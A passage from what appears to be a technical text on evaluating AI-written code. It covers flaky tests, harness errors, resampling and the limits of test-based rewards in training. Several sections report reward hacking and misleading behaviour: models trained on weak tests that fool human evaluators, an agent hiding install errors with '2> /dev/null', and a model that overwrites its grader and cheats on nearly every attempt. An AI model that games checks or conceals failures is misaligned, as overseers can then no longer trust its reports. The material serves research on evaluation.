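The variation can come from the test, the code or the machine, and the rater sees the same failed test in each case. Suppose a test of a generated chess game makes a move, waits one second and checks that the computer has replied. The test is at fault if the request set no time limit and the game sometimes needs 1.2 seconds. The code is at fault if two parts of the game occasionally update the board at the same moment and lose a move. The machine is at fault if other programs use up its memory and the operating system shuts the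 game down.

### Common causes

In *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests*, Luo, Hariri and colleagues (2014) inspected 201 changes that probably fixed flaky tests in the Apache Software Foundation's open-source projects. They identified the cause in 161 cases and sorted the causes into ten categories, seven of which appear below.

| Cause | Fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not waiting for something to finish | 74 | A test gives a server two seconds to respond, and the server takes three |
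| Concurrency | 32 | One part of a program reads through a table while another part changes it |
| Test order | 19 | A test reads a file that another test was supposed to write first |
| Network | 10 | A remote server doesn't answer |
| Clock and time zone | 5 | A test fails if it runs across midnight in the UTC time zone |
| Randomness | 4 | A test fails only when a randomly chosen byte is 0 |
| Floating-point arithmetic | 3 | The last digit of a total depends on the order of addition |

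The other three categories are failing to release resources, handling files carelessly, and assuming that an unordered collection has a fixed order.

The server example comes from the database HBase, whose developers replaced the two-second pause with a wait that ended as soon as the server responded. The test failed only if there was no response within three minutes. Problems caused by test order can stay hidden for a long time. The move from Java 6 to Java 7 changed the order in which a popular testing tool found the tests in a file, so a suite that had always passed could start to fail even though nobody had changed the program.

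Floating-point numbers are approximations, so the order of addition can change the result. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. If several processors each add up part of a long list and combine their results as they finish, the total can vary slightly between runs. This makes a test flaky if it requires exact equality instead of allowing a tiny difference.

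AI models also write flaky tests. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared tests written by AI agents and by people in open-source projects, and found random or otherwise unpredictable values in 5.2% of the agents' tests and 3.1% of the people's. Such values can make a test flaky, but these tests were not confirmed to be flaky.

### How small failure rates add up

*Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reports that about 1.5% of all test runs at Google gave a flaky result and almost 16% of tests were flaky to some degree. About 84% of the changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test. Another Google post, which evidently counts flaky tests differently, puts the share at 1.65% of all tests but 25.46% of those that use an Android emulator, a program that imitates a phone. GitHub's *Reducing flaky builds by 18x* (2020) reports that flaky tests caused a failed build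 on 1 in 11 commits (saved changes to the code) until a new system for managing such tests cut that to 1 in 200.

Even a very low rate of spurious failures matters in a large suite. Suppose each of 100 tests fails spuriously 0.5% of the time, independently of the others. Correct code passes them all with probability 0.995<sup>100</sup>, or about 61%, so the suite rejects it about 39% of the time. A suite of 12 such tests would reject it about 6% of the time.

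Spurious failures of this kind affect correct and wrong code alike, so they reduce *s* and *f* in the same proportion. This weakens the evidence from a failure but doesn't change the evidence from a pass. For the stronger suite in the earlier Bayes' rule example, a pass would still raise the rater's belief from 0.60 to 0.83, but a failure would lower it only to 0.44 instead of 0.10.

A passing run is weaker evidence that code is correct when the code has intermittent faults, and most raters see only one run. Code that fails 1 run in 20 has a 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, chance of passing ten runs in a row. It would take 59 runs to reduce that chance below 5%.

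### Rerunning failed tests

Engineers usually respond to a suspicious failure by running the test again. Google let its engineers mark a test as flaky, and then reported a failure only if the test failed three times in a row. The table compares this rule with three others. It assumes that one test exposes a fault that occurs half the time, and that correct code is run against the 100 slightly flaky tests described above.

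| Rule, applied to each test | Chance of accepting the faulty code | Chance of rejecting the correct code |
|---|---|---|
| Run once | 50% | 39% |
| Pass at least one of three runs | 87.5% | 0.001% |
| Pass at least two of three runs | 50% | 0.7% |
| Pass all three runs | 12.5% | 78% |

Rerunning a test until it passes almost eliminates false alarms, but seven times out of eight it also accepts a program that fails half the time. Requiring three passes rejects most such programs, but also most correct ones. A rater is better off seeing every result than only the verdict from either rule, because "failed, passed, failed" differs greatly from "failed, passed" followed by a hundred more passes.

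The table treats runs as independent, but reruns a few seconds apart often share the condition that caused the first failure, such as an overloaded processor. They also share the date and time zone.

### Flaky failures that reveal real bugs

This function returns the date on which a yearly subscription comes up for renewal:

```python
from datetime import date

def renewal_date():
    today = date.today()
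    return today.replace(year=today.year + 1)
```

A test that runs the function passes every day until 29 February 2028, when the function crashes because 2029 has no 29 February. A developer who reruns the test the next morning will see it pass and may call it flaky. But the failure came from a real bug, and the function would also have crashed for customers who subscribed that day.

In 38 of the 161 cases that Luo and colleagues classified (24%), developers changed the program as well as the test, and 94% of those changes fixed a bug in the program. More than a fifth of these flaky tests had therefore exposed a real bug. The study didn't cover flaky tests that nobody ever fixed, and the share may be different among those.

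*The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) examined 10,000 consecutive builds of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's system reruns a failed test up to five times and ignores the failure if any rerun passes. Tests that were flaky at some other time revealed more than a third of the newly introduced faults. The researchers also tried existing methods for predicting which tests are flaky. These methods were correct for 99.2% of the tests they flagged, but following them would have meant dismissing 76.2% of the failures caused by real faults.

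The methods went wrong because they judged tests instead of individual failures. A flaky test can still fail because of a real fault. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and recommends asking whether an observed failure is flaky, given the environment in which it occurred. The figures from the Chromium study probably understate the problem, because the study counted a failure as a real fault only if every rerun also failed. It would have counted an intermittent browser bug as flakiness.

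### Memory and processor limits

Some tests are flaky only on a slow or crowded machine. In *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests*, Silva, Gruber and colleagues (2023) ran the tests of 52 projects 300 times under each of many combinations of processor, memory, disk and network limits. For 46.5% of the flaky tests, the failure rate depended on these limits. One test failed in 2 of 300 runs with four processors and in 80 of 300 with a tenth of a processor.

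Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how computing resources affect scores. The company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for AI coding agents, under six resource configurations, with the same Claude model, tasks and surrounding software. The benchmark recommends an amount of processor power and memory for each task. The strictest configuration shut down an attempt as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the least strict had no limit.

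| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strictest configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No significant difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher |

Tripling the resources prevented many crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit raised the score by almost 4 more points, although infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, because the agents could now use approaches that needed more memory. On one statistics task, some models began by installing large software packages, which used up the memory under tight limits before they had written any code, while others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed far less. The memory limit therefore partly determined which skill the task measured.

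The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the two setups are documented and matched. It has also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, but hasn't measured the variation.

Scores can vary even when the machines are identical and the tests are stable, because an agent writes different code on each attempt. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a model's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

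Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, removed this source of variation by retesting saved patches. They took 1,929 evaluations from the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies itself, and repeated each one three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one. Only two evaluations gave different verdicts when repeated with four processors, and both involved the same task. Flaky tests seem to be a minor problem for a screened benchmark in a fixed software environment. A rater shouldn't assume that a new suite for a generated web application is equally stable, because it hasn't been screened in the same way.

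### Missing packages and services

In 23 of those evaluations, all six reruns agreed with one another but not with the archived verdict. Nine involved tests that fetch a web page, and the new setup had no network access. Seven followed a change to the benchmark's list of required tests. The last seven remain unexplained, but the disagreements disappeared when the researchers used a second computer. Rebuilding the software environments, which can bring in different versions of the same tools, changed the majority verdict in 16 evaluations.

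Cutting off the network stops an agent from downloading the official solution, but the grader must then store in advance every software package that the code needs. If it stores only those that the reference solution uses, a correct solution that relies on a different version of a package won't run.

Ding and colleagues reconstructed a store of this kind for 11 SWE-Bench Pro tasks written in Go. The reference solution passed on all 11. Of 15 AI-written patches that had passed with network access, six failed with the store and passed once the researchers added the packages those patches needed. The researchers had chosen tasks where such failures were likely, so six in 15 doesn't show how common they are in general. When they only switched off the network for a broader sample, all 59 of the accepted Go patches they could check still passed. The 11-task experiment does show that a setup can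 be unfair to other solutions even when the reference solution passes.

### Harness errors that look like results

The harness, the software that installs the code, runs the tests and reports whether they passed, can also contain bugs. SWE-bench's harness identifies passing tests by searching the log for certain patterns. Yu and colleagues found that it misread log entries that ran over two lines, and in one Django task it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. With a corrected version, they found 64 wrong patches in SWE-bench Lite and 79 in SWE-bench Verified that the original harness had counted as passing.

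Harness errors can also turn a pass into a failure. *Beyond Final Code* (2025) describes three SWE-bench tasks that all eight AI agents in the study "failed". In one, every agent's patch passed every test, but the harness still marked the task as unsolved. In the other two, the harness failed to set up or find the tests. When very different programs fail in the same way, there is good reason to suspect the harness.

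*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) audited early training runs and found that about 16% of a coding model's attempts contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. Wrong system settings alone had corrupted the test verdict on 6–7% of samples. The developers had first blamed their training algorithm. After repairs, the overall error rate fell below 2%.

A run that never started should count as no result. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) excluded 141 of 746 failed attempts from its analysis of agents' mistakes because they had crashed before the agent's first step. *LEGO-RL* (2026) recommends reporting setup failures explicitly instead of scoring them as zero. But if tasks are left out, the score covers less of the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when evaluating o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure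 problems.

### Records that separate code faults from machine faults

The error message is the first thing to check. "Expected False, got True" means the code ran and returned an answer the test didn't accept. "Connection refused" or "no space left on device" suggests a problem with the machine. A missing-module error is harder to interpret, because the environment may lack a package, the code may have failed to declare one, or the tests may require a name that doesn't appear in the task, as in the pylint case.

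The number of tests that ran also matters. If a suite has 12 tests and the log shows that only 9 ran, the other 3 provide no evidence. A program that stops early without an error can look like a success, so Fetanat counted a run as a pass only if it printed a special marker after the last test.

Control runs on the same machine also help. Ding and colleagues ran the reference solution and an empty patch three times each, and kept a task only if the reference solution always passed and the empty patch always failed. If the reference solution fails, the rater has learned little about the candidate. If the reference solution passes while the candidate repeatedly fails with a wrong answer, a fault in the machine is unlikely.

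For failures that come and go, the rater needs the result of every run, the test order, the random-number generator's seed, the date and time zone, the package versions and the resource limits. With these, someone can recreate the failing conditions instead of waiting for them to recur. Atlassian's *Taming Test Flakiness* describes a system that saves each test run's duration, environment, retries and error messages. The company attributes about 15% of failures in one of its main code repositories to flaky tests.

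Without such records, even a very large change may stay unexplained. When Fetanat generated new answers with two trained models, the share of invalid Python rose from under 1% to more than 60%. The records of the original model files and settings were incomplete, so the cause remains unknown.

Even good records don't always show whether the program or its environment caused a failure. If the system shuts down a program for using too much memory, the limit may have been unreasonably low or the program may be wasteful. Running the reference solution under the same limit helps to tell which. So does rerunning the candidate with more memory, because a program that keeps using up whatever memory it gets is probably faulty.

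## What happens when ratings based on tests train a model

The fourth premise is that nobody shaped the code to pass these particular tests. A programmer can violate it deliberately by hard-coding the expected answers, and training can violate it without anyone intending to, because a model rewarded for passing tests learns to write whatever passes. A milder use of tests is to draw many answers from a model and keep one that passes. This changes which tasks the passing programs come from but leaves the model unchanged.

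### Drawing many candidates

Suppose only 1% of a model's attempts at a hard task are correct, and that all of the correct attempts pass the tests, as do 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the 10 correct ones pass, along with 99 of the 990 wrong ones. Only 10 of the 109 passing attempts, about 9%, are correct.

If the attempts are independent, the first program to pass still has a 9% chance of being correct, however many attempts it took. But a single attempt passes only 10.9% of the time, while at least one of 50 attempts passes 99.7% of the time. Repeated sampling therefore almost always produces a passing program for a task that a single attempt would usually fail, but that program is usually wrong.

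Such tasks are easy to find at the edge of a model's ability. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 answers to each of a set of maths problems, and for many problems only a small fraction of the answers were correct.

The effect is clearest when easy and hard tasks are mixed. Suppose there are 1,000 hard tasks like the one above and 1,000 easy tasks on which 80% of attempts are correct, and the tests for both are of the same quality.

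| | One attempt per task | Repeat until something passes |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a correct passing program | 810 | 1,067 |
| Tasks with a wrong passing program | 119 | 933 |
| Tasks with no passing program | 1,071 | 0 |
| Share of passing programs that are correct | 87% | 53% |

Repeating solves more tasks, but it also produces almost eight times as many false passes, and further attempts can't raise the 1,067. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that this ceiling is general, because resampling can't lower the chance that a passing program is wrong. That chance limits accuracy however much computing power is available. They also found that a model's accuracy on a single attempt was strongly correlated with its false-pass rate on two sets of short exercises, and concluded that a weak model can't match a sufficiently strong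 one by trying more often. When they included the harm of accepting wrong code, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

The number of attempts is useful to a rater who doesn't know how hard the task is. In the mixed set, a program that passed on the first attempt has an 87% chance of being correct. A program that passed after ten failures has about a 9% chance, because ten failures in a row would hardly ever happen on an easy task, so the task is almost certainly hard.

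### From selection to training

Developers can also train a model to imitate the programs that pass. On the hard task above, about 91% of those programs would be wrong.

Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection many times. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes a group of answers, often eight, to the same request. Training then makes each answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. If one answer is correct, another is a false pass and six fail, training boosts the two passing answers equally. If the only answer that passes is wrong, training makes only that answer more likely.

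Suppose a model asked to write the leap-year function gets it right 50% of the time and checks only for divisibility by 4 another 15% of the time. The remaining 35% of its answers fail the tests on 2023 and 2024. Training on those two tests eliminates the failing answers. If it leaves the other two kinds in the same proportion, the model will write the correct function 77% of the time and the divisible-by-4 version 23% of the time.

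The model has improved, but the tests have become useless for rating it. Before training, 30% of its wrong answers passed (*f* = 0.30 in Bayes' rule), and a pass raised a rater's belief that an answer was correct from 0.50 to 0.77. After training, all of its wrong answers pass (*f* = 1), so a rater who starts at 0.77 should stay there after seeing the result. The model didn't have to learn any trick for this to happen, because the only wrong programs left were those the tests couldn't detect.

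### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) looked at whether raters can avoid this problem by writing new tests. Part of the study used programming problems from APPS, the collection in the earlier AlphaCode audit.

The team first ran a pilot, in which people checking such programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complex inputs such as very large numbers. There weren't enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the team built a reward that imitated this habit. Each problem had an average of about 34 tests, and the model was rewarded if its program passed the two simplest, defined as those the starting model's programs passed most often. The correlation between this reward and people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between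 different people's verdicts.

Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then judged whether programs the model had written before and after training were correct. They weren't told which version had written each program. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct judgments. The researchers counted a program as correct if it passed all its APPS tests.

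| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' verdicts that were mistaken | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that evaluators approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of programs that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, while the share that were correct barely changed. The second row covers only problems that both versions got wrong, so harder problems don't explain the difference there. If 35% of the programs were correct and evaluators approved 80% of those, an approved program would have had a 59% chance of being correct before training and a 47% chance after.

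The evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the later programs. They spent 558 seconds on average, up from 540, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. But wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, whereas wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first one. In one problem about counting words inside and outside brackets, the evaluator was certain that the trained model's program was correct because it passed four tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the problem's full test suite.

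The trained model had never seen the evaluators' tests. Learning to pass two simple tests evidently helped it pass other simple tests, probably because simple tests resemble one another. New tests are therefore a weak safeguard if they are the same kind the model trained on.

Wen and colleagues also found that wrong programs from the trained model had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators found them harder to follow and relied more on running tests. These programs also contained fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

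For comparison, the team also trained the model with a reward it earned only by passing all the tests. People judged its programs on 160 of the original 250 problems. Correctness improved this time, and the share of wrong programs that people approved rose much less than it had after training on two tests. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't explain the main result, which probably came from the weak reward.

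### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's software and argued that bugs may explain much of the study's findings. In the programming part, the software cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left roughly 30–35% of them incomplete and may have made some problems impossible to solve. It also limited the model's answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read.

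The critics reran only one experiment, in which a model answered questions about long stories. The cuts there were far more severe, and in about 86–88% of cases the shortened story didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given any of the story. The critics supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and revised the instructions. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators.

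When Chandna and colleagues put the cuts back but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The cuts therefore can't fully explain the original result, and the newer model or the revised instructions must also have mattered.

The original team replied that such cuts are common in popular training software. They said they had deliberately made the rewards flawed to imitate raters with limited time or information, and had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

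The reply is more convincing for programming than for question answering. A reward model that can't see the story has no way to reward a correct answer, so the original result is weak evidence about training with a reasonably informed rater. In the programming part, the main flaw in the reward was that it used only two tests. The paper describes this openly, and the evaluators did something similar. The critics themselves would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect there. The comparison run also suggests that the two-test reward was the main cause, because it presumably had the same limits on length but misled evaluators much less.

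The direction of the programming result therefore probably holds, but its size is uncertain because it comes from one small model and ten evaluators. Nine of the ten made more mistakes after the model's training, and the increase was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.049). The finding about tangled code is the most doubtful, because the limit on answers could also explain it. Some programs counted as correct may also have been wrong, since the AlphaCode audit found many false passes in APPS. The programming reward used a few simple tests and no human ratings, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when training rewards people's votes.

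### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even a very careful rater judges only what appears on the screen. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what a model learns from such ratings. Let *G* be the true value of everything the model did, and let *G*<sub>obs</sub> be the value the rater expects after seeing only part of it. The rater's errors in each direction are

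$$E^{+} = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^{-} = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}}).$$

*E*<sup>+</sup> is how much the rater overestimates the work, and *E*<sup>−</sup> is how much the rater underestimates it. Ordinary RLHF assumes that raters see everything, so it trains the model to maximise *G*<sub>obs</sub> instead of *G*.

Lang and colleagues proved that when the behaviour that looks best to raters isn't actually the best, it must have at least one of two faults compared with the behaviour that is. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to raters. In *deceptive inflation*, the work looks better to raters and they overestimate it by more. In *overjustification*, raters underestimate the work less, but its true value is lower because the model gave up something useful to make a better impression. "Deceptive" describes the effect on raters, which the model need not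 intend.

The paper's main example is an AI agent that installs graphics software while a rater reads the log. The agent can add `2> /dev/null` to a command, which discards that command's error messages. If one of the packages doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failed installation.

Suppose a rater gives a skipped installation a value of 0, a visible failure −2 and a hidden failure −5, since a hidden failure is harder to repair. If the rater thinks a silent log has a 20% chance of hiding a failure and otherwise means the installation was skipped, its expected value is 0.2 × (−5) = −1. That is better than the −2 for a visible failure, so when both attempts have failed, the rater votes for the one that hid its error. Training on such votes teaches the agent to hide errors. With these values, the preference reverses only if the rater thinks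 the chance of a hidden failure is above 40%.

Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem, overjustification. In a second example, a successful installation normally prints no message, but the agent can choose to print a long log that the rater would prefer not to read. If the rater suspects that silence means the agent skipped the work, the agent learns to print the log every time.

Similar choices come up when people rate generated applications. One program shows an error message when it can't load a customer's records, while another catches the error and displays an empty list. A rater who doesn't know that the customer has records will probably prefer the second. An AI judge that receives only screenshots has the same problem.

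One partial remedy is to account for the rater's limited view in the training calculation. In four small simulations, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while the adjusted method found it in three. But the method requires knowing what raters believe when they see a given screen, and the ratings may lack some information altogether. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so ratings alone can't show how much the rater dislikes agents hiding errors. Other options are to pay for some ratings based on a full view, or to let raters question the model about what it did.

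The theorem describes behaviour that is optimal under unlimited ratings, and real training stops well short of that. It shows the direction in which ratings change a model's behaviour, but doesn't predict how much a particular model will change.

### Random errors in test results

When test results provide the reward directly, no rater can be misled, but the tests can still be wrong. The effect of random errors depends on how much more often correct code passes than wrong code. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, call this difference *J*, so *J* = *s* − *f* in the notation of Bayes' rule. If *w* is the chance that the model writes wrong code, their simplified model of GRPO gives

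$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2.$$

Here η is the learning rate and σ measures how much the rewards vary. When *J* is positive, wrong code gradually disappears. When it is zero, training favors neither correct nor wrong code, and when it is negative, wrong code replaces correct code. The stronger suite from the Bayes' rule example has a *J* of 0.65, and the weaker one 0.35. By this formula, training with the weaker suite would be slower but would still reduce wrong code.

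Experiments with deliberately corrupted results on Python tasks confirmed that training reverses when *J* goes below zero. False passes did more harm than false failures. *Checking the Checkers*, a review by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that at a *J* of 0.3 the model scored 14.6 when most of the errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false failures, compared with 20.8 with clean results.

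Moderate noise in test results can do little damage to training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on short Python exercises and reversed every test result for some groups of answers. When they reversed 20% of the groups, the average score stayed within 1 percentage point of training on clean results, though the uncertainty allows for a loss of up to 2.9 points. A reversed group pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction, but at this rate four correct groups outweigh each reversed one. When they reversed 40% of the groups, performance dropped substantially.

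That averaging works because the researchers drew new errors each time the model saw a problem. But a gap in a test suite is the same on every attempt. The two-test leap-year suite always accepts the divisible-by-4 function, so for that function *s* and *f* are both 1, *J* is zero, and more training doesn't help.

### Errors a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built consistent errors into a program that checked answers to arithmetic problems. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format, and the errors only delayed training. Training suffered more when the checker consistently passed wrong answers.

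In one run, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word, but its arithmetic was still mostly sound. In another run, the checker accepted any answer containing "python", and the model learned to write something that looked like a Python program and make up its output. Gupta and Joshi report an accuracy of 64.3% for the first run and 0.6% for the second, compared with 85.6% for training with an accurate checker.

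The checker's initial error rate didn't predict the outcome. A checker that accepted near misses both above and below the right answer stopped progress early, because almost every answer soon earned the reward, which left GRPO almost no differences in reward to learn from. A checker that accepted them on only one side made fewer errors at first but caused accuracy to collapse.

A model that can change the tests can earn the reward even more easily. Gupta and Joshi describe one experiment in which a small model could overwrite the program that graded it. By the end, it was cheating on 99.9% of its attempts, and only 1.2% of its answers were correct.

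Ordinary gaps in tests may be much less harmful, at least for small models. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained copies of a model on 250 short Python exercises. One group earned rewards for passing the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 per exercise. Rewards were 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests. But on new problems, scored with the larger kind of suite, the two groups differed by only 0.20 points, and the data make a gap of more than 0.75 points unlikely.

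Zhang checked all 2,821 answers that had earned a reward from the weak tests but failed the larger suite. About 48% were wrong programs that the weak tests had missed, while most of the others failed because of problems such as faulty extra tests or time limits. Yet false passes didn't become a larger share of the rewarded answers as training went on, even in runs twice as long with two other models. The models had produced the same kinds of wrong answer before training. This resembles the leap-year calculation above, in which training removed code that failed and left existing false passes in place.

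These results don't necessarily contradict those of Wen and colleagues. Zhang's models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters and worked on basic exercises, so there were often correct answers to reward. Wen's APPS problems were harder, and the reward used only the two tests that were easiest to pass. When tasks are hard and tests are weak, much of the reward goes to wrong code, as in the sampling calculation. Zhang also didn't measure whether people found the wrong programs more convincing.

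Raters should be most cautious about a pass when the task is hard for the model and the tests resemble those it trained on. A persistent search can find incorrect code that passes even well-known tests. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which an automated attacker tried to get a patch known to be wrong past the tests for SWE-bench Verified. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt, and on 28.5% when it could keep trying.

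## How people and AI judges use execution output

Even sound test results improve a rating only if the rater uses them well. Raters can over-rely on execution output by treating a run as proof of more than it showed, such as assuming that castling works in a chess game after watching ten ordinary moves. They can also under-rely on it by not running the code or by ignoring what a run showed.

The most direct way to test whether output helps would be to take programs already known to be right or wrong, show their output to some raters but not others, and count each group's mistakes. None of the available studies does exactly this. Some compare people who had more or less help running the code, and others measure how often raters agree rather than how often they are right.

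### Seeing the values inside a program

Running a program normally shows only what it prints. To see a value from the middle of a calculation, a programmer has to add a print statement and run the program again. In live programming, the editor displays the values on each line and updates them whenever the code changes. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this helps people judge code written by an AI model.

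The study had 17 participants, 15 of them students. Eight used an editor with the live display, while the other nine had a Run button and a panel that showed what the program printed. Both groups could run the code, but the group without the live display had to work harder to see what it was doing. Each participant had ten minutes per task and five AI-written suggestions to choose from.

One task was to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a string, choosing the alphabetically first pair in a tie. None of the five suggestions did this correctly. The other task was to calculate statistics about dogs from a table with missing entries, and two of the suggestions were correct. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the participant submitted correct code or had worked out what was wrong with the chosen suggestion when time ran out.

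Six attempts failed, all by people without the live display. Three people submitted wrong code for the letter-pair task without noticing the error. Three, including one who also failed the letter-pair task, ran out of time on the table task while still trying to judge the suggestions.

This difference between the groups was not statistically significant (*p* = .206 for each task). If three failures were distributed at random among 17 people, all three would be in the same group about one time in five. The study is more useful for showing how people went wrong.

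All three who submitted wrong code had overlooked the tie rule. One never ran the code. The other two ran only one suggestion, and only on the string that came with the task. That string contained a tie, so it could have exposed the fault. But few people can see at a glance which letter pair is most common in a string, so they had no expected answer to compare with the output. Running a second suggestion would have helped, because some suggestions gave different answers for the same string and at least one had to be wrong. One of the two had also trusted a comment in the code about resolving ties alphabetically, although the code below it didn't do this.

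Five of the eight people with the live display found the problem by looking at intermediate values, where two letter pairs had the same count. The other three found it by reading the code or trying their own test cases.

Ferdowsi and colleagues describe submitting wrong code as over-reliance on the AI, and running out of time as under-reliance on it. These categories don't match how people relied on *execution output*. Of those who submitted wrong code, one never ran it and so relied on output too little, while two stopped after a single run and relied on it too much. The people who ran out of time wanted more output than they could easily get. One ran several suggestions without adding print statements and saw a result from only one suggestion. Another added a print statement to each suggestion in turn and lost track of which ones had looked promising.

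Easier access to output may also lead people to read less. On the table task, people with the live display spent a median of 14% of their time in the panel that listed the suggestions, compared with 30% for those without it. That is reasonable if the code has to work on only one table, which is how participants understood the task. It is riskier when the code has to handle any input, because the display shows results only for the input that somebody tried.

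### Reviewers who had time and could run the code

An OpenAI study shows that people can miss bugs even when they have plenty of time and can run the code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) introduced CriticGPT, a model trained to point out problems in code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then had other contractors from the same pool review it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult reference manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review.

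The reviewers caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT, although the models only read the code. The bugs should have been hard for models in particular, because the contractors who inserted them were supposed to check that a model missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

One of the paper's examples suggests why a run may not help. The function should return a list containing *n* empty lists:

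```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

Running `n_lists(3)` displays `[[], [], []]`, as a correct version would. But the result contains the same inner list three times, so adding an item to one adds it to all three. A reviewer who runs the function once will see nothing wrong, though one who knows how Python handles lists may spot the fault by reading the code, or will know to change one inner list and check the others.

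McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' poor results mainly to short reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. They don't report how often reviewers ran the code. Some reviewers may not have run it, while others may have run it and been wrongly reassured by the output.

The models caught more bugs than people did, but they also reported many more trivial or imaginary problems. Contractors who worked from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and they reported fewer imaginary problems than the model did alone. The models in this study are long out of date, so the size of the gap is mainly of historical interest.

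### Maintainers who knew that the tests had passed

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how experienced reviewers treat code that has passed its tests. Four active maintainers of the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR told them that the changes had passed an automated grader built from tests, but not whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each change or ask for revisions, as in their normal work. They could not run the tests.

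The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted in the past, and approved only 68% of them. To allow for the maintainers' strictness and inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted acceptance score was 24.2 percentage points below the test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

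The maintainers did not treat a pass as decisive. But METR had no comparison group of reviewers who didn't know the test results, so the study can't show whether knowing about the pass made the maintainers more lenient.

The maintainers gave a main reason for most rejections. Some changes were rejected for functional faults, because they did not fix the reported problem or they broke other code. Others were rejected only for the quality of the code, such as needless length or a failure to follow the project's conventions. Only the functional faults count as false passes, since clumsy code can still meet the specification. The 24-point gap therefore does not measure how often the tests passed wrong code. The earlier estimate from PatchDiff, that 11% of passing patches were wrong, comes closer to measuring this.

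The balance between the two kinds of fault varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers found more functional faults in its passing changes. The improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality, which the tests did not measure. GPT-5 wrote lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

A rater scoring only correctness shouldn't mark down a correct change for its style, but one deciding which change a project should adopt has good reason to consider code quality too.

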